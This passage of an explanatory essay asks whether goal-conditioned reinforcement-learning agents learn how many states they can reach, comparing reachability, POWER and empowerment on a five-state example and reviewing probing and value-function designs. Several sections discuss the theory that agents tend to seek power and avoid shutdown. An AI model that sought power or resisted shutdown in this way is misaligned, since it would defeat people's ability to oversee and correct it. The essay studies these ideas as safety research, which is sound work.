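# Do agents trained to reach many goals learn how many states they can reach?

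## What would it mean for an agent to represent how many states it can reach?

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one agent to reach many different goals. The agent learns how well it can get from each situation to each goal, but it doesn't necessarily learn to represent how many states it can reach from its current one. For example, a robot that can find its way to every room in a building has learned something about each room, but it may not represent the number of rooms it can reach. If it did, that number should fall when a door locks behind it and cuts off some of the rooms.

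### States, goals and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. A *state* is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment. In a house with a vase, for example, a state consists of the agent's position and the condition of the vase. If the agent breaks the vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact, even though it can still walk anywhere in the house.

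At each step the agent takes an *action* and the world moves to a next state, perhaps with some randomness. The agent's *policy* is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent starts there and follows that policy.

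Goal-conditioned training adds the goal as a second input, so the policy and the reward both depend on the state and the goal. Papers define the reward differently. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (Yang and Pajarinen, 2025) gives the agent −1 at every step until it reaches the goal and 0 at the goal, so a higher value means fewer steps to go. *GCHR* (2025) uses a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and interprets the value as a measure of how likely the policy is to reach the goal, and when.

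The choice of reward matters less than it seems, because the value under one can be converted into the value under the other. For a goal N steps away, the discounted −1 rewards add up to −(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ). Multiplying this sum by 1 − γ and adding 1 gives γ^N.

Either way, training produces a *goal-conditioned value function* V(s,g), which estimates how well the agent can reach goal g from state s. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the usual way to avoid learning a separate function for every goal. A universal value function approximator (UVFA) is a single network that takes both state and goal as input and can generalise to new goals.

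### Reachability in a world of five states

The *reachable set* of a state contains all the states the agent can get to from it, in any number of steps or within a stated number. It treats a state one step away and a state a thousand steps away alike. A graded version comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, who wanted agents that do their task without needless damage to their surroundings. Their *discounted reachability* of state y from state x is

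R(x;y) = max over policies of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over whatever randomness the world contains. If the agent never arrives, N is infinite and γ^N is 0. If it is already there, N is 0 and R is 1. When training pays 1 on first arrival and nothing else, R(s;g) is exactly the value V(s,g) that a perfect learner would end up with.

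R also obeys a recursion, so it can be learned one transition at a time. For x different from y, R(x;y) is γ times the expected reachability of y from the next state, maximized over actions.

The measure mixes delay with risk. With γ = 0.9, R is 0.81 both for a goal that the agent is sure to reach in two steps and for a goal that it reaches in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches. Setting γ to 1 removes the effect of delay, so R becomes the highest probability of ever reaching the goal, which is either 1 or 0 in a world without randomness.

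As an example, a small world has five states, S, D, H, A and B. The agent can move from S to D, which is a dead end, or to H, but it can't return to S. It can move in both directions between H and A and between H and B. It can also stay in any state. Nothing is random, and γ = 0.9. Each row of the table gives the discounted reachability of the five states from one starting state, followed by the size of its reachable set, which includes the starting state.

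| From | to S | to D | to H | to A | to B | States reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 5 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From S, the agent can still reach every state. If it steps to H, it can never return to S or reach D, and if it steps to D, it can never leave. A short horizon doesn't show all of these differences. Within one step, the agent can be in three states whether it starts from S or H, so the two look equally open.

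The number of reachable states is one candidate for "the total". Another is POWER, the measure in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which averages a state's normalised optimal value over many reward functions. A third is empowerment, the largest amount of information an agent's choices can carry about its future state. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) equates empowerment in deterministic worlds with the logarithm of the number of states reachable within a given horizon.

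### Computable, decodable, used

"The agent represents the total" can mean that the total is *computable* from what the agent has learned, that it is *decodable* from the agent's internal activity, or that the agent *uses* it. These meanings are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

The total is computable if it follows from what was learned. For example, counting the nonzero entries in a row of the table above gives the total. Krakovna and colleagues built something close to this into their experiments, in which an agent moved around small gridworlds while a table recorded how reachable each state was from every other state. At first the table marked all states as unreachable from one another, and every transition the agent made opened or shortened some paths. They subtracted a penalty from the reward equal to the average loss of reachability over all states,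 comparing the current state with a baseline, such as the state the agent would be in had it done nothing.

In the five-state example, the baseline is staying at S. Compared with that, stepping to D reduces reachability by 1 for S, 0.9 for H and 0.81 each for A and B, an average of 0.704 over the five states. Stepping to H reduces it by 1 for S and 0.9 for D, an average of 0.38. The penalty is therefore larger for stepping into the dead end, D. In one of the gridworlds, an agent with no penalty pushed a box into a corner, where it could not be retrieved. With this penalty, the agent took a longer, safer route. But the designers wrote the sum over states, and the agent learned only the values that went into it.

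The count can be computable from a network without being decodable from it. A network that holds V(s,g) takes one goal at a time, so getting the count means querying it with all five goals and adding up the results, and nothing in its training required that addition. Computability also reveals little about what the agent has learned. In a fixed world the count depends only on the state, so any encoding that distinguishes the five states determines the count, however little the agent has learned. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point using information theory: an image carries the same information whether its pixels are in order, scrambled or encrypted, and no layer of a network can add information that its input lacked. Layers can, however, make information easier to extract.

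The number of reachable states is decodable if a simple readout can recover it from the network's activity. The usual tool is a probe, a small and often linear model trained to predict some quantity from the activity of one layer. McGrath and colleagues applied probes to AlphaZero, a system that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Some probes predicted the overall score that the conventional chess program Stockfish 8 assigns to a position. They did very badly early in AlphaZero's training, but after 64,000 training steps, a linear readout from layers past the tenth explained more than three quarters of the variation in the score. The difference in piece counts was easiest to read at an early layer and much harder to read in later layers, even though the board position still determined it. The later layers had either dropped it or stored it in a form that a linear readout misses.

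A good readout needs a control, because a readout can be accurate before the agent has learned anything. In the five-state example, suppose the network's input has one unit per state, so that unit 1 is on at S, unit 2 at D, and so on. A linear readout of that input can fit any five numbers, including 5, 1, 3, 3, 3. McGrath and colleagues guarded against this kind of problem by testing on held-out positions, training probes on the raw input too, and trying to predict random numbers.

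Controls of this kind don't rule out the possibility that the probe is reading a different quantity that correlates with the reachable count. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe can succeed this way. Here the obvious candidate is the number of moves available right now. Counting staying put as a move, that number is 3 at S and H, 2 at A and B, and 1 at D, and its correlation with the reachable count is about 0.85. A probe for the reachable count would therefore score fairly well on a network that represented only the number of immediate moves.

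A high probe score doesn't show that a network uses the information the probe finds, and a low score doesn't rule it out. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied this in a network trained to count the objects in an image. They trained probes to read the count from different parts of the network, and tested whether copying activity from one image's run into another's changed the output. In the final layers, probes read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the activity there didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from those patches, but copying the activity of a single object from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2.

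An agent uses its total of reachable states if changing that total inside the network changes what the agent does. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of this kind of evidence, though for plans rather than reachability. Its agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The researchers used probes to decode, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. They then built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long route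 in 90 to 99% of cases, against roughly 30% for random vectors of similar size. The same kind of edit to the routes of boxes worked in 56 to 81% of cases, still far more often than random vectors did.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) states the rule behind this order of work, which is that evidence of an association does not justify a causal claim. A probe measures an association, while an edit measures the effect of an intervention. A successful edit shows an effect under the conditions tested, but it does not show that the experimenters have found the only mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new situations.

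Such an experiment would be harder for the reachable total than it was for Sokoban plans. An agent at S with the goal A will step to H and avoid D because R(H;A) is 0.9 and R(D;A) is 0, without using any total, so its behaviour alone is weak evidence that it represents one. An experimenter would have to find activity that encodes the count at D, raise that count from, say, 1 to 3, and see whether the agent steps to D more often. The edit would also have to leave the values of the separate goals unchanged, because changing those would alter behaviour whether or not the agent represents a total. Keeping them unchanged is difficult because the total is their sum. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a general requirement that such interventions be complete for the property in question and selective with respect to everything else.

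Whether agents learn how many states they can reach matters because researchers disagree about what capable agents will pursue. Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that many later researchers have named power as such an aim, with resources and information as ways of getting it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents need not pursue something just because it is useful. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few of them rob banks, because they care about other things as well. A learned count of reachable states could bear on this objection. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training tends to instil goals that correlate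 consistently with reward across tasks. If very different learners all represented how many states they can reach, that quantity could become something an agent pursues whatever its task. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite some evidence that different learners arrive at shared concepts, and prove conditions under which one learner's concept must be a function of another's, but whether a count of reachable states meets those conditions is a further question.

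## Which quantity measures the options open from a state?

The count of reachable states, POWER and empowerment each measure an agent's options as a single number. A fourth measure, mean reachability, averages over goals. The table gives all four for the five-state example.

| State | Reachable states | Mean reachability (γ = 0.9) | POWER (uniform rewards, γ near 1) | Empowerment (two or more steps) |
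|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 5 | 0.884 | 5/6 | 2.32 bits |
| H | 3 | 0.56 | 3/4 | 1.58 bits |
| A, B | 3 | 0.542 | 3/4 | 1.58 bits |
| D | 1 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 0 bits |

All four measures put S at the top and D at the bottom, but the gap between them varies. By the plain count, S is five times as open as D, but its POWER is less than twice D's. At these settings, only mean reachability separates H from A and B. In larger worlds the measures can also rank states differently, so it matters which one a researcher looks for inside an agent.

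### Mean reachability

*Mean reachability* is discounted reachability averaged over all goals. In a world of n states,

M(s) = (1/n) × the sum of R(s;g) over all goals g.

From H, the five reachabilities are 0, 0, 1, 0.9 and 0.9. They add up to 2.8, so M(H) is 0.56. From A, the sum is 2.71 because B is two steps away instead of one, so M(A) is 0.542.

As γ approaches 1 in a world without randomness, M(s) becomes the count divided by n. With a smaller γ, nearby states contribute more, and mean reachability can reverse the order that the count gives. Suppose one state begins a one-way corridor of ten states, and another is a hub with seven neighbours. Ten states are reachable from the start of the corridor and eight from the hub, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted sum is 6.5 for the corridor and 7.3 for the hub.

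### POWER

Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* starts from a philosophical account of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A reward function can represent a goal, and the optimal value V*(s) measures how well an agent starting from state s could achieve that goal. Turner and colleagues therefore measure power by averaging V*(s) over a distribution of reward functions, with two corrections.

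One concerns the present. Every plan from s includes the agent's presence at s right now, so a state that happens to carry a high reward would look powerful even though the agent has no choice about it. They subtract the present reward, R(s). The other correction concerns scale. Over an endless future, the discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Without the present step they add up to γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ brings that sum to exactly 1. The definition is then

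POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions. POWER is thus the (discounted) average reward per step, from the next step on, that an agent could expect if it learned its reward function now and acted perfectly from then on.

For the table, each of the five states gets an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent at D can only collect D's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent at H with γ near 1 goes to the best of three states and stays there. The largest of k such rewards averages k/(k + 1), which gives 3/4 for H and 5/6 for S. At γ = 0.9, travel time matters, and POWER is 0.818 at S, 0.75 at H, 0.738 at A and B, and 0.5 at D. H stays at 0.75 because its three options are at most one step away.

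POWER also depends on whether the agent can stay in the state with the highest reward. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, there are two neighbouring states, and the agent can remain in only one of them. If the other state has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step. The POWER of the state where it can stay is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.58 for γ near 1. If the agent could stay in both states, this would rise to 2/3, although the number of reachable states would still be 2.

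With a different distribution of rewards, POWER and mean reachability turn out to be almost the same thing. Suppose the reward function picks one goal state at random, with equal chances, and pays 1 for every step the agent spends there and nothing elsewhere. Suppose also that the agent can stay at any goal it reaches. If it arrives after N steps, it collects γ^N + γ^(N+1) + …, which is γ^N/(1 − γ). The optimal value for goal g is therefore R(s;g)/(1 − γ), and its average over all goals is M(s)/(1 − γ). The present reward is 1 if s happens to be the goal, which has probability 1/n, so it averages 1/n. Putting both into the definition gives

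POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (M(s)/(1 − γ) − 1/n) = (M(s) − (1 − γ)/n)/γ.

Since γ and n are the same for every state, this kind of POWER ranks states in the same order as mean reachability. In the five-state example, it is 0.96 at S, 0.6 at H, 0.58 at A and B, and 0.2 at D. Goal-conditioned agents train on rewards much like these, so averaging a perfect learner's values over all goals would give POWER, up to a shift and a change of scale.

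How much an extra option adds to POWER depends on whether rewards are single goals or uniform. With γ near 1, going from three reachable states to five raises single-goal POWER from 0.6 to 1, but uniform-reward POWER only from 0.75 to 0.83. Under uniform rewards, every state gives some reward, so an agent with three options will usually find a decent one. Under single goals, only one state gives any reward, so each unreachable state adds to the chance that the agent gets nothing.

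### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much information the agent's choice of actions can convey through the state it ends up in. When nothing is random, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states, so the one-step value is 1.58 bits at S and H, where the agent can reach three states, and 1 bit at A and B, where it can reach two. The table gives the values from two steps on.

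When randomness makes the results of some choices hard to tell apart, empowerment falls below the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe it as the logarithm of the *effective* number of states the agent can bring about. They computed it for a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, where 20% of moves went in a random direction. Over three steps, empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats (units of the natural logarithm), or about 5 to 16 effective states. It was generally high in the centre and low in the corners, and it rose near a waiting passenger, where the taxi had an option it lacked elsewhere.

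Turner and colleagues object that the usual definition of empowerment uses an arbitrary horizon. In some worlds, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never converges to a long-run value. They also object that the definition depends only on where the agent ends up. They construct two small worlds in which empowerment is equal at every horizon, but the agent can choose an intermediate state and a later state independently in only one of them. They think POWER handles both cases better, but they allow that a version of empowerment based on whole paths might too.

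In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) avoid the arbitrary horizon by letting the agent run for a random time, continuing after each step with probability γ. They also replace fixed sequences of actions with *skills*, which are policies that can react to what happens. Their main distinction is between *potential empowerment*, the most information that any set of skills could carry from a given state, and *effective empowerment*, the information that one particular set of skills does carry. A hiker who stays on a mountain peak has high potential empowerment, which becomes effective empowerment when the hiker's skills lead down different trails. An agent at H whose skills all lead to A has zero effective empowerment, however many other places it could have gone. Most current methods that learn skills by maximizing information increase effective empowerment, but potential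 empowerment is closer to the everyday idea of having options.

In the five-state example with γ = 0.9, potential empowerment in this sense is 1.75 bits at S, 1.26 at H, 1.13 at A and B, and 0 at D. These values are lower than those in the table because the random stopping time may come before the agent has got anywhere. Like mean reachability, this version gives H and A different values.

Potential empowerment also has a geometric meaning, which Ji and colleagues prove by extending earlier work. Each policy has an *occupancy*, the probability of finding the agent in each state when the clock stops. All the occupancies achievable from a state form a region in the space of probability distributions. Potential empowerment is the radius of that region, the distance from its centre to the farthest occupancies when the centre is chosen to make that distance as small as possible. Distance is measured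 by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects how easily one distribution can be told from another by observation.

At H, for example, an agent can stay, go to A and remain there, or go to B and remain there. Going to A produces an occupancy of 0.1 at H and 0.9 at A. The centre of the region has probability 0.418 at H and 0.291 at each of A and B, and all three plans lie 1.26 bits from it. At D only one occupancy is possible, so the radius is 0.

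The geometric result makes precise an older observation that states with high empowerment tend to be central, though not necessarily in the middle of the map. In one experiment, Ji and colleagues used a 5 × 5 grid with walls, a hallway, and a key at the top of the hallway that opened closed areas. They calculated each state's potential empowerment and used it as the agent's reward. Starting at the bottom of the hallway, the trained agent fetched the key before going to the centre of the grid, where its empowerment was higher with the key than without it. Because the researchers calculated empowerment from the known rules of the grid, the experiment shows which states have high empowerment, but it doesn't show that agents work this out for themselves.

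A second set of grids, 8 × 8, had walls with narrow openings. With γ = 0.5, empowerment was high at the doorway and at the centre of each half. With γ = 0.95, it was high mainly at the doorway. Ji and colleagues prove an identity that helps explain this. If an agent repeatedly tries to reach a future state from the same starting place, potential empowerment measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much sooner the agent succeeds by committing to one suitable skill than by picking a skill at random each time. In a doorway, committing to "left" or "right" makes a large difference. The plain count with no step limit would be the same at the doorway as everywhere else, because in a connected grid every cell can reach every other.

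### Does more empowerment mean better results on unknown tasks?

Researchers have long conjectured that empowerment is useful whatever the agent's later goals turn out to be. Ji and colleagues prove a limited version of this. In their setup, an agent has a set of skills available from some state and then learns its reward function. The rewards of different states are independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero, and in the simplest case all have the same variance. The agent picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Call the average result J, for adaptation. In a world with finitely many states,

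J ≥ I/(c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

where I is the information the skills carry about the future state, in nats. J is therefore at least about half of I. In small test worlds, the bound became tighter as actions led more reliably to their targets and looser as the number of targets grew.

Despite the lower bound, the state with more empowerment is sometimes the worse one to be in. In Ji and colleagues' counterexample, one starting state has two skills, each of which always reaches its own target. Another has three skills, each of which reaches its own target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60. Measured over the targets alone, empowerment is 1 bit in the first state and only 0.57 bits in the second. The second state's skills still adapt better, with J at 0.95 against 0.80, because having a third reward to choose from outweighs the loss of precision.

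Part of that advantage comes from how the paper scales rewards. It sets each target's reward variance equal to the number of targets, so the rewards are more spread out in the three-target case. With a variance of 1 in both cases, the two clean skills come out slightly ahead, 0.56 to 0.55. But even with equal variances, three skills can have a higher J while carrying less information. If they hit their targets with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1, they carry 0.66 bits, compared with 1 bit for the two clean skills, and J is 0.59 compared with 0.56.

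Ji and colleagues prove that, in continuous spaces, skills can carry unbounded information while the differences in return between them are as small as one likes. For example, an agent might have a million skills that lead to a million distinct points, all within a millimetre of one another. The skills carry a lot of information because the points are distinguishable in principle, but if nearby points have similar rewards, it hardly matters which skill the agent picks.

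The result also relies on a reward distribution that favours no direction. If an agent can choose among K targets, but every target always gives the same unknown reward, its choice still carries information that grows with log K, yet it gains nothing from choosing. High empowerment doesn't help an agent whose likely goals differ in ways it can't influence.

### What counts as a different state?

All of these measures depend on how the world is divided into states. Suppose we split A into ten nearly identical states, perhaps one for each of ten positions of a picture on the wall. The agent can go from H to any of the ten, and from each it can stay or return to H. Nothing important has changed, but the number of states reachable from H rises from 3 to 12. Its empowerment rises from 1.58 to 3.58 bits, and its POWER with independent uniform rewards rises from 3/4 to 12/13. Mean reachability rises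 from 0.56 to 0.78 at H and falls from 0.2 to 0.07 at D, even though D is still the same dead end.

Splitting can also reverse the order. Thorstad imagines replacing the state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of states, each one step from every other, which the agent can never leave. If D becomes a Dreamland of ten states, an agent inside it can reach ten states, while an agent at H can still reach only three. Mean reachability is then 0.65 inside Dreamland and 0.2 at H, and POWER and empowerment are also higher in Dreamland. This ranking is odd if the ten states stand for slightly different ways of counting sheep.

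Thorstad thinks this poses a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. They could accept that most agents would prefer Dreamland, in which case designers could make shutdown attractive just by adding states to it. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states are all much the same. But then the number of states isn't what matters, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state no longer works.

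In a blog post, *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner answers a similar objection. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal model of states, actions and transitions that these definitions use.) The objection is that the "game over" screen in Pac-Man is really a huge number of different states, so most goals would favour dying at once. Turner replies that the way the agent encodes its observations determines what counts as a state. If the agent receives game screens as input, one "game over" screen is one state, and saying otherwise misdescribes the encoding.

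This seems right in that it gives a definite answer for any particular agent, but it doesn't make that answer a good measure of optionality. Two robots in the same building can have different counts because one receives a room number and the other a camera image. In a more extreme case from the same post, a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. Different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state, and POWER is equal everywhere. In the five-state example, if an agent with three buttons had a log of all its button presses in its state, it could produce as many different futures from D as from S.

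Modellers can repair each measure, but each repair requires a judgement about which differences matter. For mean reachability, they can give each of the ten versions of A a tenth of an ordinary goal's weight, which restores the value at H to exactly 0.56. For POWER, they can give similar states similar rewards. If all ten versions of A share one reward, an agent at H again chooses among three options, and POWER at H returns to 3/4. For empowerment, they can limit what the sensors distinguish. Jung and colleagues add a little random noise to deterministic continuous systems because, without it, nearly every action leads to a distinct state and empowerment is at its maximum almost everywhere.

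Ji and colleagues make a similar correction in their reward distribution. When they split a state into two equal parts, they give each part half the original weight and a reward with twice the original variance. If each skill divides its time equally between the parts, the distribution of its returns stays the same. This explains the scaling in their counterexample. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which develops a measure of how much power people have, goes further and rejects single states as goals, partly because such a set of goals works poorly when the model of the world is refined.

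How to combine the goals is a separate choice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes several conditions for a measure of one person's power. One is that adding a goal the person can't reach should leave the measure unchanged. The sum of reachability over goals meets this condition, but the mean doesn't, because the extra goal lowers it. Another is that shifting ability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power. A person who is certain to achieve one of two goals, but not the other, would then have more power than someone with a 50% chance at each. The probabilities sum to 1 in both cases, so neither the sum nor the mean meets this condition. Summing the squared probabilities would instead give 1 for the first person and 0.5 for the second. Whether reliability should earn this extra credit is debatable, but using a plain average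 assumes that it shouldn't.

### Is POWER a good measure of power?

A common objection to POWER is that the choice of reward distribution can produce almost any answer. The post *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies* points out that a state has maximal POWER if the distribution puts all its weight on a reward function that assigns 1 to that state and 0 to every other state. If that state is D, then D has POWER 1 and H has POWER 0.

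Turner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and respond with a weaker claim that holds for any bounded distribution. They consider the distribution together with every version of it produced by swapping rewards between states. The example has five versions, one for each state that could carry the reward. H has more POWER than D in three of them, when the reward is at H, A or B, and less in one, when it is at D. They tie when the reward is at S, because neither can reach it. Turner and colleagues prove that if the options at one state, after a suitable swap of labels, are among the options at another, then the second state has more POWER than the first in at least as many versions as it has less.

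This is a good defence of the claim that H is more open than D, but it is weaker as a prediction about a particular agent. As Thorstad notes, an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. If designers have trained it to want D, the fact that most permutations of its values would favour H does little to predict what it will do.

A single number also ranks every pair of states, even where there may be no fact about which is more open. The agent can reach every state from S that it can reach from H, so S offers at least as much as H on any reasonable view, if we ignore delay. But H and D have no reachable states in common, so ranking them requires an assumption about goals, such as treating all states alike. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves that many options remain unranked even if we assume that no outcome is special. Without more information about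 what the agent wants, no notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank all options. There may likewise be no fact about whether the two clean skills or the three blurred ones leave more options open, since reasonable measures disagree about them.

A state's high POWER also doesn't mean that an agent should go there. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples with uniform rewards, a state has a POWER of 3/4 and its neighbour has 2/3, yet moving to the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions and a detour for the rest. POWER measures how well an agent could do on average once it is in a state, but whether the agent should go there also depends on its own reward function and its other options.

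Finally, Thorstad objects that POWER isn't the kind of power that worries people about AI. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its own goals, but those might be to help people or save whales, and the definition doesn't involve control over anyone else. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they also write that they don't yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking POWER disempowers others. The objection matters for arguments about catastrophic risk, but much less if POWER is only meant to measure the options open to the agent.

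## What does a value function trained on many goals contain?

A perfect goal-conditioned value function assigns one number to every pair of state and goal. A state's mean reachability is the average of its numbers over all goals, so it can be computed from the value function. How the network combines the state with the goal largely determines whether mean reachability is also decodable, and researchers have used several designs since 1993.

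### From a table to a network

*Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented DG-learning, an algorithm for agents whose goal keeps changing. The agent keeps a table of DG(s,a,g), the expected number of steps to goal g if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally after that. When action a takes the agent from s to s′, the agent shifts DG(s,a,g) towards 1 plus the smallest entry for g at s′.

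A move has the same result whatever goal the agent was trying to reach, so a single move can update the entries for every goal. Kaelbling describes this "all-goals updating" in a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* (1993). It let the agent learn to reach changing goals from an order of magnitude less data than ordinary Q-learning needed, but the computation per move grew in proportion to the number of states.

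The total of expected steps is a poor measure, though, because one unreachable goal makes it infinite. From D, for example, the agent can never get to H, so the entry for that goal grows without limit as updates continue. In the five-state example, the average is finite only at S, where it is 1.2 steps. It is infinite at the other four states, so it doesn't distinguish H, from which the agent can no longer reach two goals, from D, from which it can no longer reach four. Discounting solves this because γ^N shrinks to 0 as N grows, so an unreachable goal adds 0 to the total.

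*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) replaced the table with many small learners called demons. Each demon estimates one value function, with its own reward, as a weighted sum of features computed from a robot's sensors. The demons share the features and the stream of experience. In one experiment, the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps while eight demons each learned to maximize a different sensor reading. When the robot instead followed the policy it was learning, it took about 25,000 steps to learn one such policy.

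Each demon's value for an action is a weighted sum of the same features, so a linear readout with the averaged weights gives the exact average over demons. But the designers fixed the features in advance, and training changed only the weights. The feature activity that such a readout would use was therefore the same before and after training.

### Universal value function approximators

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, used one network for all goals, so that experience with some goals could help with others. Their main design has two streams. One turns the state into a list of k numbers, the state embedding φ(s), and the other turns the goal into a list of the same length, the goal embedding ψ(g). A simple function then combines the two lists, usually the dot product:

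V(s,g) = φ(s)·ψ(g) = φ₁ψ₁ + φ₂ψ₂ + … + φₖψₖ.

They compared this with a plainer design that joins state and goal into one long input and passes it through a single network.

If the true values are available, the two streams can learn separately. Schaul and colleagues arranged the values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They then found a short list of numbers for each state and each goal, such that the dot product of a state's list and a goal's list approximately equaled their value in the table. They trained one stream to output the state lists and the other to output the goal lists. In a small gridworld, this was about ten times faster than training the whole network at once.

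An agent usually has only its own experience, so it learns by a version of Q-learning. Q(s,a,g) is the value of taking action a first, and V(s,g) is the largest of these over actions. After a move from s to s′, the agent picks a goal g and updates

Q(s,a,g) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a,g) + α γ V(s′,g),

where α is the learning rate and V(g,g) stays at 1. (This form matches discounted reachability. Schaul and colleagues don't discount the step of arrival.) Suppose the agent already has the right values at H and moves there from S. For goal A the target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and for goal H it is 0.9. For goal D it is 0, so the agent learns that going to H is no way to reach D.

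An agent trained on many goals fails most of its early attempts, so it has few successes to learn from. The usual remedy is *hindsight relabelling*, which *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. The agent stores each move of a failed attempt with the original goal, then stores the same moves again with a goal it did reach during the attempt. It recomputes the rewards for the new goal, so the second copy records a success.

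Andrychowicz and colleagues tested this on strings of bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a particular string. A standard agent solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits, and relabelling raised that to 50. They also tested three simulated robot-arm tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up and placing a box. The agent solved none of them without relabelling, but with it solved all three almost perfectly. For each move, the best version picked four or eight replacement goals from the states reached later in the same attempt.

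A UVFA can act well without approximating the whole table accurately. When Schaul and colleagues approximated the values for a four-room gridworld, behaviour reached the optimal level with only a few embedding dimensions, but the errors in the values kept shrinking as they added more. To act well, an agent only has to rank the available moves correctly for each goal. Mean reachability depends on the values themselves, so an agent that reaches its goals well can still estimate it poorly.

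UVFAs also estimate values for goals that never appeared in training, with mixed accuracy. In a gridworld with deadly lava, training on a random half of the goals gave useful values for the other half. When the training goals were in three rooms and the test goals were in a fourth, the agent scored 24% on a scale from 0% for random behaviour to 100% for optimal behaviour. In Ms. Pac-Man, a UVFA trained on the values of 29 pellets produced value maps for five other pellets that resembled the maps from demons trained directly on those five.

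### The table and its averages

In the five-state example, a perfect learner's values are the discounted reachabilities given earlier. The last column averages each row to give the state's mean reachability, M(s).

| V(s,g) | S | D | H | A | B | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.884 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
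| A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.542 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.542 |

If training pays −1 per step, as Andrychowicz and colleagues' did, the averages need only the conversion given earlier for single values: an average of −4.4 at H becomes 1 − 0.1 × 4.4 = 0.56. (Some critics instead estimate how densely a policy will visit each state, a distinction that Yang and Pajarinen draw, and their rows mean something else.)

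Training doesn't require the agent to learn the row averages in the last column, and the agent couldn't learn them by applying the same update to the averages. Suppose an agent at S had to choose its first move before finding out its goal. Its average value would be 0.816 if it stayed, 0.704 if it moved to H and 0.38 if it moved to D. The row average of 0.884 is higher than all three because the agent can choose a different first move for each goal. To compute it, the agent has to find the best move for each goal before averaging.

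In some worlds the last column wouldn't be worth learning anyway, because the total is the same in every state. In the bit-flipping task, an agent can get from any string to any other, and the number of strings at each distance is the same wherever it starts. With n bits, M(s) is ((1 + γ)/2)^n everywhere, or about 0.61 for 50 bits at γ = 0.98, the discount factor Andrychowicz and colleagues used. An agent can master that task without the total ever changing. In the sliding task, the target lies beyond the arm's reach. Once the puck has slid away, the arm can't bring it back, so the total falls.

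### When a linear readout is guaranteed

If the network combines its embeddings by a dot product, the average over goals simplifies:

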